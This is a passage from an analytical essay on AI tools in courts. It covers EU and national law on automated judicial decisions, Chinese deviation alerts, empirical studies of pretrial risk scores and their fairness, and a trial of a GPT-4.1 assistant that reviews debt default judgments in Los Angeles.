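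The law is unsettled on how far the CJEU's SCHUFA judgment applies to courts. If a ministry or company scores a party and sends the result to the judge, the arrangement is much like SCHUFA's. If the court runs the tool itself, one body controls both the software and the decision, so the gap in legal protection that concerned the CJEU is narrower. Judges also have duties that loan officers don't, such as hearing both sides and giving reasons. But the CJEU looked at what banks did with the score, and a judge's duty to think independently is not evidence that judges do so. A recommendation that judges nearly always follow, or a draft they nearly always sign unchanged, can probably fall under Article 22 of the GDPR. Search results are much less likely to, because they don't decide anything about the person.

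A high rate of agreement doesn't prove that the tool has much influence. Suppose judges follow 97 of 100 recommendations. If they would have reached the same result unaided in 95 of those 97 cases, the tool changed two outcomes. If they would have done so in only 70, it changed 27, too many for the court to honestly describe the tool as support. The CJEU did not ask for this comparison, but a court can make it by having judges decide a sample of cases before they see the recommendation.

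Even where Article 22 applies, it gives parties limited protection. It covers only human beings, so a company sued for a debt can't rely on it. Under other articles of the GDPR, ordinary data protection authorities can't supervise courts acting in their judicial capacity, and legislatures may restrict the Article 22 right in order to protect judicial independence and proceedings. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed redrafting Article 22, so its wording may change. England, where the fitter sued, has its own version of the rule, and the SCHUFA judgment doesn't bind English courts.

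Criminal cases in the EU come under Directive 2016/680, which covers personal data that police, prosecutors and criminal courts use to investigate, prosecute or punish offences. Article 11 requires member states to prohibit decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. Only a law can authorise exceptions, not the person's consent, and that law must at least guarantee human intervention. The article also bans profiling that leads to discrimination on the basis of sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health. The SCHUFA judgment interpreted the GDPR, but the directive's wording is much the same. A defence lawyer could therefore argue that a bail score that judges almost always follow is already the decision, though it is uncertain whether the CJEU would agree.

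### Lines in French, Italian and Spanish law

France has had a rule on this since its 1978 data protection act. Under Article 47 of the current text, a court decision that involves assessing a person's behaviour may not be based on automated processing of personal data intended to evaluate aspects of that person's personality. This part of the article doesn't contain the word "solely", so a judge who relied on a personality score could not defend the decision by saying that a human had made the final choice. The rule doesn't cover software that evaluates something other than personality. It would probably apply to a program that rated the customer's honesty from her payment history, but not to one that proposed £1,500 from the invoice and the photographs.

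Article 15 of Italy's Law 132/2025 reserves to the judge every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and adopting orders. This plainly excludes an automatic judgment on the fitter's claim, but it is less clear whether a judge who reads a recommendation, finds it sensible and adopts it has assessed the evidence. *Il legislatore italiano dinanzi all'IA nel cd. "dominio Giustizia"* (Galgani, 2026) describes the law as transitional and deeply uncertain in interpretation and application.

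Until the EU AI Act is fully in effect, Article 15 also lets the Ministry of Justice authorise trials and use of AI in the ordinary courts, after consulting the national AI authorities. That power will presumably last longer because the Act's high-risk duties have been postponed to December 2027. A judge's exclusive right to decide is somewhat weaker if a ministry chooses the software that prepares the file.

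Spain distinguishes degrees of automation most explicitly. Royal Decree-Law 6/2023 (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2023) defines an automated act as a procedural act that a suitably programmed system produces without human intervention in the individual case. It limits these acts to procedural steps and simple decisions that need no legal interpretation, such as numbering pages, issuing copies, archiving a case or declaring a judgment final. The system must make each automated act identifiable and traceable, and the court must be able to reverse the act or perform it manually. *Una cartografía de las actuaciones procesales automatizadas* (2026) argues that the category covers fixed-rule software but excludes AI, and that the legal safeguards are still insufficient.

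Article 57 of the decree-law defines an assisted act as one for which the system generates all or part of a draft that may support a ruling. The draft has no force until the competent judge or official validates the final text. The system may generate a draft only at the user's request, and the user must be free to change all of it. The request requirement is important because it means the judge can read the file first, instead of finding a conclusion already drafted when they open it.

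The Consejo General del Poder Judicial, the judiciary's governing council, added detailed rules in its *Instrucción 2/2026*, in force since 30 January 2026. In case work, judges may use only AI supplied by the council or the justice administrations, and the council audits the administrations' tools. Judges may use this AI for legal search, organising case files, administrative support, and internal summaries and working drafts that decide nothing. They may also request draft rulings if they personally review and validate them, completely and critically. They may not delegate decisions or the assessment of evidence to AI, or use outputs that directly or indirectly constrain their freedom of judgment. They may use AI to profile people or predict their behaviour only where the law expressly authorises it. Judges may use outside tools to prepare or study, but only with publicly available material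 and never with data from a case.

Two of these rules are hard to reconcile in the fitter's case. The judge may request a draft judgment but may not delegate the assessment of evidence, and any draft must say whether the customer paid the £600. The judge can easily follow both rules by deciding that point before requesting the draft. The instruction requires the judge to review the draft critically, but not to decide the point first.

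The instruction also states that AI drafts never count as automated decisions. This is sensible as an order to judges not to treat drafts as decisions, but it can't settle the legal question, because "decision" in Article 22 is a term of EU law and the CJEU applied it by looking at what happened in practice. If judges signed 99 of every 100 drafts unread, the statement would do little to keep those drafts from counting as automated decisions.

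A disciplinary case suggests that a judge's penalty can depend on whether using AI counts as "support". ZOL FM's *CGPJ multa a juez por usar ChatGPT en una sentencia* reports that the council fined a judge for using ChatGPT in a judgment. The official in charge of the case had also proposed a 15-day suspension because the judge had used AI as a partial substitute for judging, but the disciplinary committee rejected the suspension because it considered the use to be support. In May 2026, apd.cat's *The CGPJ opens proceedings against a judge who used ChatGPT* described proceedings, possibly in the same case, against a provincial court judge who had uploaded a whole case file, had ChatGPT draft the ruling and left his own questions in the text. If it was the same case, the committee treated as support a complete draft from a tool that the instruction does not allow for case data.

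### China's alerts: advice or pressure

China's highest court limits AI to an assistive role as firmly as any European body does. The Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, issued on 8 December 2022, forbid AI to decide in a judge's place, however far the technology advances. They allow AI results to be used only for reference, and users may decline the tools or stop using them at any time. According to Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, the *Opinions* were still the principal guidance on AI in the Chinese judiciary in August 2025. In March 2026, Caixin Global's *China's Top Court Draws Red Line on AI in Courtrooms* reported that the court's president, Zhang Jun, had again told the national legislature that AI must keep an assistive role and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility.

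The same opinion encourages courts to develop software that warns of departures from the usual standards of judgment. It lists these warnings under court management, alongside inspection for irregularities and prevention of corruption, but lists the supply of similar cases under help with cases. It also allows AI results to serve as a reference both in deciding cases and in supervising judges. The opinion's right to opt out may let a judge decline a drafting tool, but it doesn't obviously let a judge opt out of being the subject of a warning.

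Suppose the fitter's claim came before such a court. The judge drafts a judgment that takes £300 off for the worktop. The system compares it with past cases about poor kitchen work, finds that most judges took off about £100, and raises an alert.

One can reasonably call this advice. The judge may not have known what other courts do, and the customer should not get three times the usual reduction just because of which judge heard her case. Sixth Tone's *Ordering the Courts* argues that making judges check precedent helps them with hard cases, limits arbitrary rulings and lets people predict results. The Supreme People's Court requires such searches before judgment, as China Justice Observer explains, so that courts treat similar cases alike. An alert that a judge can answer also leaves more freedom than the older alternative. For many years, superiors in Chinese courts had to approve judgments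 before judges could issue them, a practice the Supreme People's Court has been cutting back.

The alerts can be seen as pressure on judges because they go to those above them. The Diplomat (2019) described systems, then mainly for criminal cases, that automatically warned a judge's superiors and prompted them to begin supervising the judge. Jamestown Foundation's *Automation and Digitalization of Justice in China's Smart Court Systems* describes a platform in the city of Yibin on which each court chooses the kinds of case to flag. The system warns a higher court, where a person considers the case, and that court may then guide the lower one. The University of Cologne's *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* (2026) found through fieldwork that judges have to justify departures, that some platforms propose corrections, and that court authorities often define which cases count as similar.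 One provincial high court described a move from "person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person".

It can be reasonable to require judges to justify a departure. English judges do so when they distinguish a precedent, but they give their reasons in the judgment, where the parties can read them and appeal. A justification sent to a superior gives the parties nothing to contest, and the recipient may influence the judge's career. The easiest way for the judge to avoid sending one is to award £100. The alerts these accounts describe therefore put pressure on judges, even if the software leaves every decision to them. The same comparison could be advice if only the judge saw it, if it linked to the cases and explained why they are similar, and if the judge had to explain the decision only to the parties. Spain's ban on outputs that indirectly condition a judge's freedom would probably allow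 that version and exclude the Chinese one. A court that already uses alerts could usefully count how often judges change a draft after receiving one, and in which direction.

### Writing down the permitted reach

The Spanish instruction is a useful model because it lists forbidden uses as well as permitted ones, but it covers all tools and case types together. A court also needs a short record for each tool, which its judges should approve before anyone uses the tool on a live case. The following procedure would produce this record.

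1. Name the tool, its version and the type of case. "Small claims for goods and services" is specific enough, while "civil work" is not.
2. List the outputs the tool may produce. For the fitter's court, these might be documents that match a query, quotations with page numbers, and a table that places each side's account of a payment next to the other's.
3. List the outputs it must not produce. In a disputed debt claim, the list should include who ought to win, a sum to award, any view on whether a witness is truthful, a score or profile of a party, and any finding about what happened at the hearing. Summaries need a further ban on evaluative wording such as "merely alleges" or "appears stronger".
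4. Ask the tool for every forbidden output, in several phrasings, before it goes into use. If it supplies one, the supplier should block that output, because a ban that depends on each judge looking away from an answer on the screen is weak. If the supplier can't block it, the court should treat the tool as one that recommends outcomes.
5. State what the judge does before using the tool. If the court allows drafts in disputed cases, the judge should first write down a finding on each disputed fact and the reason for it. For the fitter's claim, two sentences about the £600 and two about the worktop would do.
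6. State who can see the outputs and the usage records. The judge's superiors should not receive alerts about individual rulings. The court can study departures from recommendations in totals that don't identify the judge.
7. Record the legal basis. If the tool recommends outcomes or drafts them, somebody should write down why Article 22 does not apply, or which law authorises the decision and what protection it gives. In a criminal case, the record should refer to the national law that implements Article 11 of the directive.
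8. Set the events that reopen the record, such as a new version, a new feature or use in another type of case. A high rate of agreement should be one of them. If judges accept more than, say, 95% of recommendations, the court should have them decide a sample of cases without the tool and compare the results.

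## Testing risk scores with the judges who use them

Even when a court has specified exactly what a tool may do, it may not know whether the tool helps. Risk scores are useful for learning how to test this because researchers have studied them with judges for years, and a prediction that someone will miss court can be checked in a way that a finding about a disputed cash payment can't. Nearly all the evidence comes from the United States, where many judges see a score when deciding whether to release an arrested person before trial.

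Most of these scores are simple. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which has had the most rigorous test, uses a person's age, current charge and criminal history, but not race or sex. It rates the risk of missing court and the risk of a new crime from 1 to 6, and flags an elevated risk of violent crime. A second formula combines these ratings with local policy and recommends either a signature bond, which releases the person on a signed promise to return, or cash bail, which the person must deposit with the court to get out.

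### Three questions about one score

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) separates three questions that people often conflate when they argue about risk scores: whether the score predicts what people do, whether it predicts better than judges, and whether judges decide better when they see it.

A supplier's validation study normally tests only how well a risk score ranks defendants by risk. A score may do this fairly well, yet a judge who has also read the police officer's account may rank them better. Even if the score is more accurate than the judge, showing it may not improve decisions, because the judge may ignore it or reject it in the cases where it is right. And even if the judge follows an excellent score, missed court dates will not fall if bail has no effect on whether people turn up.

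### Does the score predict?

The share of predictions that come true is a misleading measure of a risk score when the event is rare. If 5 in 100 released people commit a new crime, a program that predicts no crime for anyone is right 95% of the time but useless, because it identifies none of those 5.

Researchers therefore measure discrimination, or how well the score ranks people. In an example with five released defendants, the two who missed court had scores of 5 and 3, and the three who returned had scores of 4, 2 and 1. Matching each person who missed court with each person who returned gives six pairs. The person who missed court had the higher score in five of them, all except the pair with scores of 3 and 4. The area under the curve, or AUC, is that share, which here is 5/6, or 0.83. Random ranking gives an AUC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

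Real scores do less well. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report a systematic review that found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial tools. A review of nine sentencing tools found values from 0.42, which is worse than chance, to 0.82. In studies with more than 500 people, the range narrowed to 0.57–0.75. Even at 0.70, a score misorders about 30 of every 100 pairs.

Calibration is a different property. If a calibrated score gives 100 people a 20% risk each, about 20 of them should miss court. Halving every figure would leave the ranking and the AUC unchanged, but a judge who reads the number would think these people half as risky as they are. Conversely, a score that gives everybody the average risk is right overall but doesn't separate higher-risk people from lower-risk ones. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, very few validation studies report calibration, although a judge who treats a score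 as a probability relies on it.

A risk score that predicts well in one place may predict poorly in another. Advancing Pretrial, a website about the PSA, reports AUCs of 0.61 for new crime and 0.66 for violent crime in Pierce County, towards the low end of the published range. The research firm PRA describes a widely used tool that failed to predict missed court dates among Native American defendants in rural South Dakota, a group that earlier validation studies had left out.

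Studies may also measure the outcome badly. Many count rearrests, which depend on where the police patrol as well as who commits crimes. Courts record missed hearings themselves, so Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put more trust in studies that count those instead.

### The people nobody can observe

All of these figures describe people whom judges released. Nobody can observe whether a person who stayed in jail would have missed court. Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem.

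Suppose 100 people have the same score. The judge releases 80 of them, and 16 of the 80 miss court. If the judge had jailed the other 20 at random, about four of them would have missed court, and the true rate for this score would be 20%. But the judge may have jailed them for reasons the score doesn't include, such as a packed suitcase and a plane ticket. The true rate could therefore be anywhere from 16%, if none of the 20 would have missed court, to 36%, if all of them would have. More data on released people won't narrow that range by itself. The released group also resembles the jailed group less when judges are better at spotting who will miss court.

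### Does it predict better than judges?

Laboratory studies avoid the problem by asking people to predict outcomes that researchers already know. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* re-examines the best-known of these studies, in which Dressel and Farid recruited 400 people online and showed each of them short descriptions of 50 real defendants. The participants were right 62% of the time, against 65% for COMPAS, a commercial score whose secrecy became an issue in the *Loomis* case. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think the design inflated human accuracy because participants learned after each answer whether they had been right. Participants without such feedback did considerably worse. Judges rarely get this feedback, and they also have to cope with irrelevant detail that the descriptions left out.

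In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) studied real bail decisions using a program made of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before. To estimate what jailed people would have done if released, they relied on cases going to judges more or less at random and on some judges being much more lenient than others. A lenient judge releases people whom a strict judge would have jailed, and how those people behave is a clue to what the strict judge's detainees would have done. For people whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers tried several assumptions.

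The judges were inconsistent. They released people with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as people with a predicted risk of 48%. Stricter judges jailed additional people from across the whole range of risk, rather than starting with the riskiest. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge. They released high-risk people when the charge was minor and treated low-risk people as dangerous when it was serious.

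In one simulation, releasing people in the order the program ranked them cut crime by up to 24.7% with the same number in jail, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no more crime. "Crime" here mostly meant missed court dates.

The simulation treated the program's ranking as the decision every time, whereas real judges would have overridden it in many cases. The result also depends on estimates for people whom no judge released. And the program was more complex than the scores courts use. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one system in the field that used advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board. They also describe a later analysis of the same data by Ashesh Rambachan, who estimated that at least a fifth of the judges made systematic errors. Replacing judges with a program only where they made such errors improved decisions, but the results of replacing them everywhere depended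 on how bad one considers jail compared with crime.

There is decent evidence that a good program could rank defendants better than many judges do. Whether a court benefits from giving judges a score is a separate question, and the best evidence on it comes from Wisconsin.

### Do judges decide better when they see it?

In 2017 Dane County, Wisconsin, began the first randomised trial of a risk score with real judges. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the trial. A clerk numbered each case as it came in, and staff calculated the PSA for all of them. The judge got a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the criminal history behind them only if the case number was even. In every case, the judge had the police officer's sworn account and could hear from the lawyers.

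Randomising solves much of the selective-labels problem. Because cases are assigned at random, both groups should contain about the same share of people who would behave well on a signature bond. Suppose judges in one group release 50 such people per 100 cases on signature bonds, and judges in the other release 53. The second group must then have about three fewer people per 100 cases who paid bail unnecessarily, even though nobody can identify them individually.

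Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues applied this reasoning to 1,891 first-arrest cases in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025). The percentages below come from counts in a 2024 preprint by Ben-Michael and colleagues.

| | Score hidden | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 70% | 76% |
| Judge set cash bail when the score recommended it | 43% | 52% |
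| Judge gave a signature bond when the score recommended it | 85% | 89% |
| Judge set cash bail, all cases | 25% | 26% |

Most of the agreement between judges and the score would have occurred without it, and showing judges the score raised agreement by only about six percentage points. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges followed the score 70% of the time, but that figure comes from the cases in which judges never saw it. Seeing the score shifted some decisions in each direction, and the overall use of cash bail hardly changed.

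Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no significant change in the error rate, in unnecessary cash bail or in releases followed by a new arrest. The same judge decided cases with and without printouts, so habits picked up from the printouts could have carried over to the other cases and hidden part of the effect. The researchers used only first arrests to make this less likely.

They also found that the PSA would have been harsher than the judge if it had decided alone. In the cases where the judge didn't see the score, the PSA recommended cash bail 36% of the time, while the judge imposed it 25% of the time. The PSA would also have imposed cash bail on more people who didn't need it. A court that considers an unnecessary cash bail at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new crime should prefer the judge. Below that ratio, the data don't show which is better. Llama 3, an older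 language model given the same information, was also too harsh.

The 2025 article used interim data from about 40% of the cases in the trial. The final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), came out earlier and found that decisions shifted modestly towards the recommendations. For example, among people who scored 5 for new crime, the share who got a signature bond fell from 58% to 45%. But 28% of people in the group with scores were accused of or arrested for a new crime, compared with 27% in the group without, a difference small enough to be chance. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness didn't change significantly either.

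Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations and are sure of neither. The PSA may have predicted poorly in Dane County, where people scored as high risk for missing court missed it only a little more often than people scored as low risk. Or the type of bail may have had little effect on behavior. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail, and that the rest would behave the same either way.

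I find the second explanation more important for other courts, because no improvement in the software would fix it.

If bail changes few people's behaviour, a county may learn more by asking how much cash bail it needs than by buying a better risk score.

Less rigorous studies report more favourable results. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies in which courts that adopted risk tools jailed fewer people and saw slightly less reoffending. But the meta-analysis rated more than half of those studies as having a serious risk of bias. Courts often adopt a score as part of a wider reform, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the score's effect from the effects of the other changes.

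### How judges' use changes over time

A score's effect can also fade. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, studied a large Texas county that introduced risk assessment overnight. Pretrial detention fell by 8.5% and release without a money bond rose by 6.5%, but neither change lasted more than two months. Violent crime before trial did not rise, though there were some signs that non-violent crime did.

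Virginia gives judges risk scores when they sentence people for felonies. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) summarises research there by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac. Higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones, but judges were lenient with young defendants whose scores were high. The public safety gains that the designers expected did not occur. Judges also used the scores less over time, a decline that *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) describes as well.

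Albright compared Kentucky bail cases in which judges received a recommendation with cases in which they didn't. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions by 30–40%. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protects judges, who can point to the score if someone they release commits a crime. This influence has little to do with better prediction, and a poor score may have the same effect. Stevenson's earlier study of Kentucky found that the first changes in bail practice faded as judges returned to their old habits.

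Dyevre and Shahvaroughi take the decline in Virginia as reassurance about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without the usual checking. It offers some reassurance about these scores, but judges may have stopped using them because they learned that the scores added little or because the novelty passed, and the studies don't settle which. A court that measures the effect six weeks after launch could easily report a success that disappears by the end of the year.

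Much of this evidence predates 2025, including Kleinberg's 2018 simulation, the Wisconsin cases from 2017 to 2019, and the main results from Virginia and Kentucky. The newer work does not overturn the earlier findings. It includes the Texas study, the journal article on the Wisconsin trial, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review, which concludes that scores have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

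### Why a score can't be fair in every sense

Suppose a court checks whether a score that flags people as likely to miss court treats two groups alike. Half of group A would miss court, compared with 30% of group B. In each group, 60% of the people the score flags would miss court (its precision), and it flags 60% of those who would (its detection rate). These equal percentages make the score seem even-handed, despite the groups' different rates of missing court.

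| Per 100 people | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would miss court | 50 | 30 |
| Correctly flagged (60% of those) | 30 | 18 |
| Flagged in all, at 60% precision | 50 | 30 |
| Wrongly flagged | 20 | 12 |
| Would return to court | 50 | 70 |
| False positive rate | 20/50 = 40% | 12/70 = about 17% |

Among people who would have come back to court, the score flags those in group A at more than twice the rate of those in group B. This can happen even if no one built prejudice into the score. If p is the share of a group who would miss court, the group's false positive rate is p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × detection rate. When precision and detection rate are the same in both groups, the false positive rates can match only if p is also the same or the score never flags anyone wrongly.

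If the court required a false positive rate of 17% in both groups, the score could not also have the same detection rate and the same precision in both. With a detection rate of 60% in each group, about 78% of flags in group A would be correct, against 60% in group B, so a flag would mean something different in each group. If precision stayed at 60% in both groups, the score could flag only about 26% of the people in group A who would miss court.

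Which measure should matter most depends on what a flag leads to. If it leads to jail, the main concern is jailing people who would have come back, which is a strong reason to look at false positives. If it leads to a text reminder about the hearing, a wrong flag does very little harm, and a court might care more about reaching everyone who needs the reminder. The choice is about values, and the court should make it before seeing the results.

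Studies often report measures like precision but leave out error rates like those in the last row of the table. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of 11 studies in which pretrial scores predicted about equally well across racial and ethnic groups, though three studies found worse prediction for defendants of colour. That review relied on a measure like precision, and error rates might have led to a different conclusion. In Wisconsin, the PSA acting alone would have imposed unnecessary bail especially often on non-white arrestees.

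The base rates may be unreliable too. If police arrest people in group A more readily for the same behaviour, a score trained on arrests will overstate that group's risk, and choosing a different fairness measure won't correct this. Leaving a trait out of the formula doesn't always help either. A score that ignores sex may overstate women's risk, because women reoffend less than men.

The same arithmetic applies to any judge who sorts people into risky and safe, so none of this is a reason to prefer judges over scores. It is harder to see with judges because they don't publish their error rates. In Kleinberg's simulation, the program could reduce racial disparities and crime at the same time. A score may therefore be fairer than current practice on several measures, even though it can't satisfy all of them.

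### What frequent overrides mean

Judges often depart from the recommendation. One reading is that they know things that the score leaves out. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) gives data errors and unusual facts as reasons to keep the power to override. The record might list someone else's conviction, or the defendant might have missed an earlier court date because he was in hospital. Another reading is that overrides bring back the inconsistency and bias that the score was supposed to reduce.

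Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested these readings in a large mid-Atlantic city. They compared each judge with what the algorithm would have achieved at the same release rate. Otherwise the comparison would be unfair to lenient judges, because anyone who releases more people will see more of them miss court. Much as Kleinberg and colleagues had, they used the near-random assignment of cases to estimate what jailed people would have done if released.

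On average, the judges' overrides of the algorithm raised misconduct, meaning missed court dates and new arrests, by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had picked cases at random. But the remaining 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Angelova and colleagues report the same split in the published version.

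The successful judges had similar politics, demographics and years of experience to the others, and they overrode the score about as often and for similar-looking defendants. However, they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The two groups also differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to aggravating factors, which predict more. They also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after another of their defendants was arrested for a serious violent crime. In a survey, the weaker judges placed far more importance on factors such as race, while the successful judges emphasised mental health, drug use and money.

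This is strong evidence for the second reading, at least for most judges in that city. It may not conflict with the Wisconsin result, where following the PSA would have led to more unnecessary bail decisions than the judge made, because the two studies compare different things. The PSA recommended cash bail more often than the judge set it, so it did worse partly because of where its designers put the threshold. Angelova and colleagues removed that difference by holding the release rate fixed. A score could rank people better than a judge does and still be too harsh. In that case, the court should change the threshold before it blames the judge for overriding the score.

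Some overrides fit neither reading. Youth predicts reoffending, so young people get high scores, but many judges also regard youth as a reason for mercy. A Virginia judge who gives a 19-year-old a shorter sentence may agree entirely with the prediction. Bail judges in Angelova's city could legally consider only the risk of misconduct, so the researchers could call an override a mistake. Sentencing has other purposes, so using the same method there would mean counting mercy as error. Not all departures in Virginia look like mercy, though. Stevenson and Doleac found that departures were associated with longer sentences for Black defendants.

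A court can therefore learn very little from an override rate alone. The same 25% could come from judges who catch errors in the record or from judges who react to last week's news, so the court also needs data on outcomes to tell which judges improve on the score. Requiring every judge to follow the score would stop the best judges from improving on it, while leaving them all free to override it would allow the others to keep making mistakes.

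### Planning a local trial

A court that wants to use a score should first establish that the law allows it, which in the EU is far from certain for bail. It can then calculate the score for several months without showing it to judges, an inexpensive way to check whether the score predicts who will miss court. If people who score 5 miss court hardly more often than people who score 2, as in Dane County, the court can stop testing.

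If the score is predictive, the court can show it to judges in a random half of cases. The court should decide beforehand which outcomes matter, how it will weigh an unnecessary detention against a missed hearing, and which fairness measure it will use. It should compare cases with and without the score after a month and again after a year.

A court needs about 1,250 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in missed court dates from 30% to 25%, at the usual 5% significance level. To detect a fall from 30% to 29%, it needs about 33,000 in each group. If bail affects only one person in twenty, as Griffin and colleagues estimate, even a perfect score could hardly produce the larger fall, and most courts will never have enough cases to detect the smaller one. Such a court could run the same trial on something more likely to change what people do, such as text reminders or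 help with transport.

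## Testing language models for file review and drafting

No later event shows whether a file summary or draft judgment was right, as a released defendant's return to court does for a prediction about release. Anyone testing a language model on these tasks must therefore have skilled people work out the right answers or rely on indirect signs such as appeals. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, had law students prepare an answer key for debt claims in Los Angeles, then tested other students with and without an AI assistant. A much larger trial in Pakistan gave judges a chatbot for their everyday work and measured how many cases their courts closed. People made the decisions in both studies, whereas in the *Judge AI* experiment a model decided a simulated appeal alone.

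### Defective claims that a court had granted

The Los Angeles study concerns debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts from lenders and sue the people who owe them. Only 6% of people sued over debts in the county respond, so most of these cases can end in default judgment. California law requires a debt buyer to file certain evidence before it can get one. Staff lawyers at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, called research attorneys, check that the evidence is there. Stanford Law School regards the court as a national leader for these checks.

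The court sends the attorneys as many as 30,000 requests for default judgment in debt cases each year. Worledge and colleagues estimate that staff spend an average of four minutes on each, based on the number of requests and the hours set aside for them. In those four minutes, staff have to verify more than a dozen points in a file of about 55 pages.

The researchers audited 188 debt-buyer cases in which the court had granted default judgment. In 4% of them, a defect should have barred judgment, such as the company having sued too late. In 10%, the court should have reduced the sum, and in 32% it should have required the company to amend its papers first. About half of the 188 cases came from a random sample of requests, chosen without regard to the outcome. The court had granted every request in that sample, including six with a defect that should have barred judgment.

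Four per cent of 188 is only seven or eight cases, so the true rate could be between about 2% and 8%. If 4% is right and other debt claims resemble these, the court grants about 1,200 judgments a year that it should refuse.

The audit also depends on its answer key. Three trained law students read each case separately against written guidelines, and the majority answer counted. Any two of them usually agreed, but most files meet most requirements, so even two careless readers who always ticked "satisfied" would usually agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this and equals (agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement). On the balance owed, readers agreed in 92% of cases, but chance alone would have produced about 84%, so kappa is 0.08/0.16, or 0.50. For the other requirements where readers found defects, it ranged from 0.60 to 0.77. The key is decent, but careful people differ on some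 of its "errors".

### How the assistant reads a file

Worledge and colleagues built their Default Assistant with judges and attorneys from the court. It covers seven requirements and breaks each into smaller questions, such as whether the complaint gives the date of the last payment.

1. Text-recognition software converts the documents, some of them scans, and stores each page separately so that tables stay whole.
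2. For each question, a search step retrieves the four or ten pages that match it best.
3. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 language model extracts the quotations and tables needed to answer.
4. Ordinary matching software looks for each extract in the original file, replaces the model's version with the exact text, and discards anything it can't find.
5. GPT-4.1 receives the surviving extracts and writes a recommendation, "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with a short explanation that cites them.

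The reviewer can open the page with the cited passage highlighted before deciding. A file that fails any of the smaller questions fails the whole requirement.

The fourth step distinguishes this design from an ordinary chatbot with a search function, because it ensures that any quotation shown on the screen is in the file. The assistant therefore can't support a recommendation with fabricated evidence, but it can still miss a page or draw the wrong conclusion. Suppose a sworn declaration dates the last payment to December 2022, but an account statement on page 48 shows that payments stopped in 2018. If the search misses page 48, the reviewer sees a wrong recommendation with an accurate quotation under it. Worledge and colleagues report that the search rarely failed on the 20 cases they used for development.

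### The trial with law students

Sixty-six law students took part in a four-hour session. They had 80 minutes of training, designed with one of the court's research attorneys, and then reviewed 12 cases each, with at most ten minutes per case. The researchers randomly assigned the students to work with or without the assistant. Both groups had the same files and checklist.

On average, the unaided students judged about 88% of requirements correctly and the aided students about 94%, a gain of 5.3 percentage points. The aided students were also 25.9% faster, taking about 37 seconds per requirement instead of 49. The table lists the seven requirements in order of accuracy gained. A debt's "charge-off" is when the original lender writes it off as a loss.

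| What the reviewer checks | Correct, unaided | Correct, aided | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment: sworn evidence supports the date, and the company sued within four years of it | 78% | 88% | 34% |
| Balance: sworn evidence supports the amount owed at charge-off | 86% | 95% | 30% |
| Address: sworn evidence supports the debtor's last address known to the original lender | 85% | 92% | 31% |
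| Chain of title: the file names every later buyer of the debt and proves each transfer | 88% | 93% | 18% |
| Agreement: the complaint includes a contract or a suitable account statement | 95% | 98% | 7% |
| Declaration: someone with personal knowledge of the records has sworn to them | 97% | 99% | 30% |
| Consistency: the request asks for no more than the complaint did | 90% | 91% | 24% |

Only the first three accuracy gains are statistically significant on their own. All three are on tasks where the reviewer has to search many pages for a fact. The time savings for chain of title and agreement could be due to chance.

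The average does not show that different checks benefited different parties. For the last-payment requirement, 32 of the 204 reviews in each group involved a defective file. The reported rates imply that unaided students rejected about 71 files on this ground, 29 of them correctly, while aided students rejected about 54, 31 of them correctly. Most of the improvement therefore came from rejecting fewer valid claims, which helps the debt buyers. Defendants gained most from the consistency check, where aided students caught 17 of 18 excessive requests and unaided students caught 11.

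Aided students caught nine out of 11 defects that should have barred judgment altogether, and unaided students caught eight, a difference of one review. The study gives good evidence that the assistant helps people find facts faster and more accurately, but very little evidence that it prevents the worst judgments.

The balance might be different in the court, because the students rejected claims readily while the court had approved nearly everything. A warning may help more when the reviewer is inclined to approve. Even the unaided students rejected more of the bad claims than the court had. They had more time than court staff do, and an explicit checklist, which isn't part of the court's standard procedure. A court could try the checklist alone first, since it costs almost nothing.

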